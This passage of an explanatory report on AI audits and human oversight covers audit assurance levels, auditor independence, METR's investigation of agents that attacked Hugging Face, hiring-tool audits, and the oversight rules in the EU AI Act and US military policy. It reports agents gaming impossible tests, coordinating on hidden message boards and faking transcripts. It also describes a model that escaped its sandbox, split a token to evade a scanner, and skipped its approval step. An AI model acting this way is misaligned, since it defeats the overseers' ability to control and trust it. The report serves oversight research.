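| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

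An auditor at AAL-1 might report that the model gave no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack during three weeks of queries. At AAL-2, she would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model she examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, she could account for the company's computing power and rule out a large secret training run.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. The two higher levels weren't yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, the auditor still assumes that the areas she samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her. The 3/n limit depends on much the same assumptions.

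The levels measure the auditor's confidence in her conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Customers may well misread the levels as a safety rating. The scheme is a proposal, and its claims about what each level can detect come from reasoning and practice in other industries. Someone could test these claims by planting faults in a company's systems and counting how many of the faults auditors find at each level. The scheme doesn't cover companies that only deploy other developers' models, like the hospital. An audit report on such a company should at least state how the auditor chose the records, how many she read and what she compared the log with.

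An audit's findings also expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when these change. They propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's decision-making, once or twice a year, and again after new releases or serious incidents. They would use software to monitor settings that can change daily. Sharkey and colleagues similarly recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to give a system new tools or wider access. If the hospital let its agent send emails as well as open records, a finding from the month before would not cover where the agent might now send those records.

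## Who audits, and what mandatory audits have achieved

An auditor with enough access and a well-chosen sample may still be unable to tell the public what she found. The hospital with the records agent, for example, might hire and pay her and be able to delete sentences from her report. The published findings may all be accurate, but patients can't know whether the hospital removed the most serious one.

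An auditor can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. If the company selects her, it can choose a lenient auditor, and if it pays her, she may be lenient to keep next year's fee. If it admits her to its premises and systems only as a favour, it can refuse next time. If it decides which questions she may examine, it can keep her from examining a problem, and if it can edit her report, it can hide a problem she has found.

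### Four kinds of auditor

| | Internal auditor | Paid outside firm | Embedded evaluator | State inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The company | The company | So far, the developer | The state |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Usually taxpayers |
| Who admits | The company | The company, by contract | The developer, by agreement | The law, if it grants a right of access |
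| Who briefs | Executives or the board | The contract, sometimes a statute | Both sides, by negotiation | The inspector, within legal limits |
| Who may censor | The company | The company, through confidentiality clauses | The developer, for confidential material | The government, under secrecy rules |

Internal auditors depend entirely on the company, but they know its systems and can inspect them at any time. Letting a board committee decide their pay and dismissal can protect them from executives, but not from the company as a whole. Outside firms have a reputation to lose with other clients. A firm with 50 clients can risk offending one of them, but a small evaluator with two can't.

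Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's than a visitor's, but they rely on the developer's goodwill to stay. State inspectors are the only one of the four groups that may not need the developer's invitation. However, they may lack the skills or staff, and a government can have its own dispute with the company, as the Pentagon had with Anthropic.

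### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI developer concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the attack came about. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a shared internal system where they could leave each other messages.

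On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to that system. The agents' heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it replaced the system, which erased the messages, and on 7 July it approved restarting the experiments. By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. They began attacking Hugging Face in earnest on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

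No law required OpenAI to let anyone investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack didn't trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's law on developers of the most advanced models. The agents were being evaluated, and the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

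### The terms METR accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July. The team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back in August for two more two-day visits.

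The seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six closely resemble questions METR had published earlier as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI requested the seventh, which is a fair question, but its answer could shift some of the blame to a faulty test. METR concluded that the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating.

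METR couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. METR could speak to staff, and talked with nine researchers in some depth, but it had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems itself.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than 100. The published report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Without this statement, readers couldn't tell a harmless cut from a serious one.

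### What METR learned anyway

On the first visit, METR received about 80 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and then about 200 more. It suspected that much was missing, so it picked 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

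For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that METR could check. METR already had some of them. It ran its test again and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all of the rest to a particular agent. It estimated that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the third invitation, the report would have relied on less than a third of the activity, selected by the company under investigation. METR had been ready to publish that version with a warning.

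The fuller records changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained these fakes, which were all small and apparently experimental. METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Many joined the attack though they recognised it was outside their task.

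METR's researchers had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on Sol, an OpenAI model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. METR didn't catch Sol in an outright lie but couldn't rule it out. An investigator in this position depends on the developer for both the evidence and the model that reads it. If the developer allowed it, she could reduce the risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to a rival company's model and comparing the two accounts.

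### What stayed out of reach

METR could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The brief also excluded how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

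METR's review also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. Nearly all its questions were about the agents. METR therefore reports that OpenAI restarted the experiments a day after erasing the first message board, but does not assess whether anybody should have known better. The decision to restart is probably the most important event in the timeline for judging the company.

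According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and running all the models involved. In July and August it had the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts.

METR writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions on drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report gives reason to doubt them. But an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to consider whether OpenAI would invite them again.

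### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since signing an agreement in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because Accenture could lose more than the fee for one evaluation if it fell out with Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

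OpenAI had already tried the idea between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood. The two researchers were accompanied by staff on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and wrote a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

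The right to publish became the main dispute in October. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposed remedy was to bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make the evaluator more dependent on one client.

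Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before have control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Its summer pilot hadn't allowed evaluators to disclose this independently.

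On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements appear to be better, at least in Apollo's case. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

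Conversations with staff have weaker protection. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alert, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. That criticism seems right, since OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs.

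### The White House accord

OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Yeni Safak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

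The board committee is a sensible addition because it gives an internal auditor someone other than the executives to report to. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could apparently comply while choosing its own auditor, paying it and setting the terms of the audit.

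Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that the White House said on 4 December that the companies would set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports a deadline. Much will depend on whether the standards address who may edit the auditor's report.

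### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual independent audits of automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

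*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students tested the law in autumn 2023 by searching for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The count doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without an audit report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use identical software, the law may require an audit from only one of them, depending on how their managers treat the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

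The compliance rate is the share of covered employers that posted an audit, so calculating it requires knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Even the count of 18 is uncertain, because one employer posted an audit while denying that the law covered its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and nobody could check whether they were right.

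The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but employers have a good reason to hide such results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for noncompliance. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

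In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When they called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case the caller was told to complain to the employer.

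All 32 companies in the review had published audits, so it is not evidence about employers that posted none. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations included doubts about the auditors' independence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to find out why it received so few complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. But most test complaints never reached the department, so it could hardly have received such evidence. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that it has this power but rarely uses it.

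The Comptroller was far more independent of the department than METR was of OpenAI. It set its own questions, made its test calls without warning and published what it found, but it couldn't make the department follow its advice.

Local Law 144 has produced some public audits and a small market for auditors, and one employer told the researchers that it doesn't use its tools for New York jobs. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. A better law could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses such a tool, and how. Failing to file a declaration would itself be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the employers that answered no. If 20 out of 200 had answered falsely, the city would know that roughly one in ten such answers is false.

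### Newer duties for developers

Laws on the largest AI developers avoid part of New York's problem because those developers are well known. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so it has no results to judge yet.

Two California bills concern AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make them register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits. That would give developers a strong reason to seek an audit without forcing them to, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to be willing to revoke certifiers' designations.

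The European Union's powers come closest to those of a state inspector. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access, including to source code, and fine developers that refuse. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer doesn't choose the experts, write their brief or edit their findings, though the Commission must protect trade secrets. The Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any model, so the effect depends on how often it chooses to do so.

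The Commission's power to demand access to models might also not have covered most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Act's rules apply to models that a developer has put on the European market and largely exempt earlier research. The Commission could probably have demanded access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents.

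## Forms of human intervention and when they count

Someone still has to act on an audit's findings. Human intervention is a person's power to approve an AI system's action beforehand, change it, interrupt it, reverse it afterwards, or suspend the whole deployment. Which form is suitable depends mainly on how fast the action happens and whether anyone can undo it.

### Before, during and after an action

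An approval gate, which makes the system wait for a person's decision, can prevent even the first bad action if the approver recognises it. It delays the system and takes the attention of people who usually have other work, so it suits irreversible actions that can wait a few minutes, such as deleting a database. The Pentagon has used gates of this kind in software development since September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, all AI-generated code must go through much the same review and testing as code written by hand, and changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions require a person's approval.

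Under supervision, the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. The supervisor usually can't prevent the first mistake but can limit the damage that follows. If an agent edits five customer records a second and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, it edits another 100 records. Supervision therefore suits work in which damage builds up slowly. It requires constant attention, which is hard to keep up when nothing happens for hours. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer accounts to a new system may leave some accounts in both systems and others in neither, so its designers should decide in advance where it can stop safely.

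Reviewing actions afterwards causes no delay and takes less work, because the reviewer can check a sample. It suits fast actions that are easy to undo, such as sorting incoming mail. But many actions can be undone only for a while. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment the same afternoon, but not after the recipient has withdrawn the money. If an official overturns a wrongly refused housing claim three months later, the family may already have lost its flat.

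Some irreversible actions, such as shooting down an incoming missile, must happen too quickly for a person to approve them. In these cases, a person has to set limits in advance on where, when and against what the system may act.

Suspension stops every use of a model or system. It suits faults that all copies share, especially ones nobody understands yet, because correcting one action at a time leaves the cause in place. It is also the most disruptive form of intervention, since it stops all the harmless work too.

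### OpenAI suspends a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a suspension of this kind. The company had given a limited number of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The competition's instructions told entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those too. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then submitted its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. This leak did little harm, but closing the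 submission couldn't undo it, and the same would have been true if the model had leaked a password.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that grants access to a system. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It told the user it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

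OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is fairly weak evidence, because the company gives no numbers and had designed the safeguards around failures like these. One "low-severity" action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so the rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored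 access. It published that claim a week after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it can't be extended to everything the company was running.

Still, this pause lasted long enough for OpenAI to change something. But before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI approved restarting its experiments only a day after it erased the agents' message board, and the agents soon had another. Whoever orders a suspension should therefore specify what has to change before it ends. OpenAI did something like this during a wider pause in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and that a significant number stayed paused until it could move them to more secure environments. Safety research also had to be moved, and OpenAI gave it priority.

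### What makes intervention more than nominal

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as effective only if the person overseeing the system meets all four of its conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what effects it has. She has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or her employer ignores objections by default. She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. She may lack this if she hasn't slept or if her job is so dull that her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users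 and others.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If an employee can't change the result or can't understand it, putting her name on the approval doesn't make her responsible for it.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately don't say how much of each condition is enough. Some of the conditions are also hard for a manager to check, since nobody can observe intentions directly. It is easier to check whether the person has enough time and the authority to refuse. Too little time undermines her understanding and, in extreme cases, her power. Anyone can calculate the time available per decision by dividing working hours by the number of decisions. Authority to refuse means she can say no without asking permission or suffering for it. If she has to write a report whenever she overrides the system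 but not when she agrees with it, she may accept recommendations she doubts.

*Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants in a simulated oversight task felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash when they had no meaningful choice. This finding doesn't show whether they prevented fewer crashes, but people who think nothing depends on them have little reason to look closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy, partly because motivated people are more likely to have the right intentions.

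### A clerk, a developer and an officer

Suppose a clerk approves 300 recommendations on benefit claims every hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. She can reject a recommendation, but reading the claimant's file to decide whether she should takes longer than that. If every rejection requires a five-minute explanation, it takes as long as 25 approvals. A system that is usually right can also make her task harder, because it becomes reasonable for her to pay attention to something else. Her approval is therefore nominal, even if her intentions are excellent. She would probably do more good by checking 30 of the claims properly, at two minutes each, and leaving the rest to an automated check.

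A developer who approves a coding agent's commands is in a better position, because no command runs until he agrees, he can refuse, and he usually has time to decide. He will recognise a command that deletes a folder, but perhaps not a long line of code that reassembles a hidden token, especially if the agent prepared the pieces an hour earlier. He also has conflicting roles, because he wants the agent to finish the job he is supposed to be checking. An agent might even remove the approval step. In another incident that OpenAI rated as low severity, its model started a second session of the coding agent Codex with a setting that skips approvals, although it didn't need the setting. The developer's approval therefore counts for clear, separate commands, as long as the agent can't change the software that enforces the approval step.

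An officer can't undo an air strike, so he has to judge the target before confirming it. To do so properly, he needs information from a source other than the system that proposed the target, and he must be able to refuse even while his superiors are waiting. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Whether or not AI had any part in that strike, an officer who sees only coordinates and the words "naval base" couldn't catch such a mistake, however conscientious he is, though a current map might help him. He can form a real judgement if he has hours to examine a planned strike, but if he gets a new target every minute, he is much closer to the clerk's position. This is why the draft contract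 standard of August 2026 rules out systems that outpace the person's judgement.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers the Act's high-risk systems and applies from the same postponed dates in 2027 and 2028 as the logging duties. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds in oversight measures where this is technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to take, or does both. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text, the system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

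- understand its capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it safely.

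An additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as face matching, bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception may therefore remove the second check in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

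The article doesn't define "effectively". It sets no limit on how many decisions one person may handle, no minimum time per decision and no acceptable rate of missed errors. It also doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer before "separately" verifying a match. Sterz and colleagues note that the article covers understanding a system's output but not its input, and has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions. They expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective, because following the technical standards gives a company only a presumption of compliance.

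The benefit clerk's employer could give her a course on automation bias, a guide to the scores and a reject button, and claim to have met every item on the list. A court might not accept this, because Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge could decide that support includes enough time, although neither article expressly rules out a 12-second review.

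### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

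The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve every target. Three senior officials generally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it before the military fields it. Some weapons don't need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so a separate program that only recommends targets to the officer may fall outside it.

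The glossary defines the kinds of weapon but not "appropriate levels". The department kept the phrase unchanged from its 2012 directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing an opportunity to clarify such ambiguities. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a missile interceptor and a strike on a building need different kinds of judgement. The directive does add some useful limits. For example, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or request more input from the operator. But the directive doesn't specify how long operators must have to decide or what information they must see.

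*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that even the term "autonomous weapons" is in dispute. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may not be the last. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that the order could signal a major change in autonomous weapons policy.

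A revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April also suggests a move from human approval to human supervision. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems where a person initiates them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the reply describes current practice. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is loose enough to permit either approach.

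### When there are too many approvals

Suppose an organisation's agents make 2,000 requests for approval a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all takes about 67 hours, so more than eight people would have to work eight hours without a break. If each person can review for six hours a day, the organisation needs 12 reviewers. Requests also arrive unevenly. If 600 come in one hour, checking them takes 20 hours of work, or two and a half hours for eight reviewers. With only two reviewers, the organisation would have less than half a minute of review time per request.

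The table shows how much reviewing the same 2,000 requests would need under different designs. The shares are assumptions.

| Design | Assumption | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval of everything | Two minutes per request | 67 |
| Gates only for irreversible actions | 300 of the 2,000 are irreversible | 10 |
| Grouped requests | 200 groups of ten, five minutes per group | 17 |
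| Automated first review | Software clears 90% and passes on 200 | 7 |
| Two-person approval | Two people check each of the 300 irreversible actions | 20 |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions saves a lot of work, but somebody has to classify the actions correctly. A submission that OpenAI's model made on GitHub might have looked reversible because OpenAI quickly closed it, but closing it couldn't undo other people reading it.

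Grouping related requests can help a reviewer notice, for example, that ten payments to one garage are all just below the limit. She could miss this if the requests reached her separately over a day. But a single bad request is easier to overlook in a group, and approving the group approves everything in it. The software should therefore group only similar requests and show any outliers separately.

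In an automated first review, software clears the requests that look safe and passes on the others. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and on some tasks this has led to more accurate decisions. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the error rate could be higher among cases no person sees. Checking 100 randomly chosen cleared requests each day would take a little over three hours and give an estimate of that rate.

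Two-person approval doubles the work, so it makes sense only for the most dangerous actions. If each reviewer misses one bad request in ten, and they make their mistakes independently, both miss only one in 100. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply follows it, the pair still misses one in ten. The software should therefore hide the first decision until the second reviewer has made hers. Two-person approval is also the only one of these designs that directly protects against a dishonest reviewer, because he would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. It protects much less against pressure from above if both reviewers answer to the same manager.

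## Experiments and field data on human oversight

Approval gates, grouped requests and second reviewers depend on people usually recognising a bad request when they see it. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that lawmakers assumed this without evidence. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents on how public bodies should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

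An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk sign off on every decision. The other two approaches need officials who improve on the algorithm, and Green thinks most research shows that they don't. One reason is automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

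Other officials err by overriding the algorithm. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as failures of oversight. That is fair for the racial disparity, but how much risk justifies detention is partly a question of values, unlike whether two faces match. Green also credits child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with overriding many of their screening tool's errors.

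Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Oversight can also shift blame from the algorithm to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false face match, the police chief and the software's vendors blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before deploying it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, which would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. It would then test whether people can oversee the system, ideally first with lay volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process,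 in which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Testing the overseers is the best part of this proposal, because it measures their performance instead of leaving people to argue about the word "meaningful". But a provider may change its model several times a year, and each change can alter which mistakes the overseers have to catch, so a result could be out of date before a council votes on it. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas someone who reviews an agent's command can often check what it would do.

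### When a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

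People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

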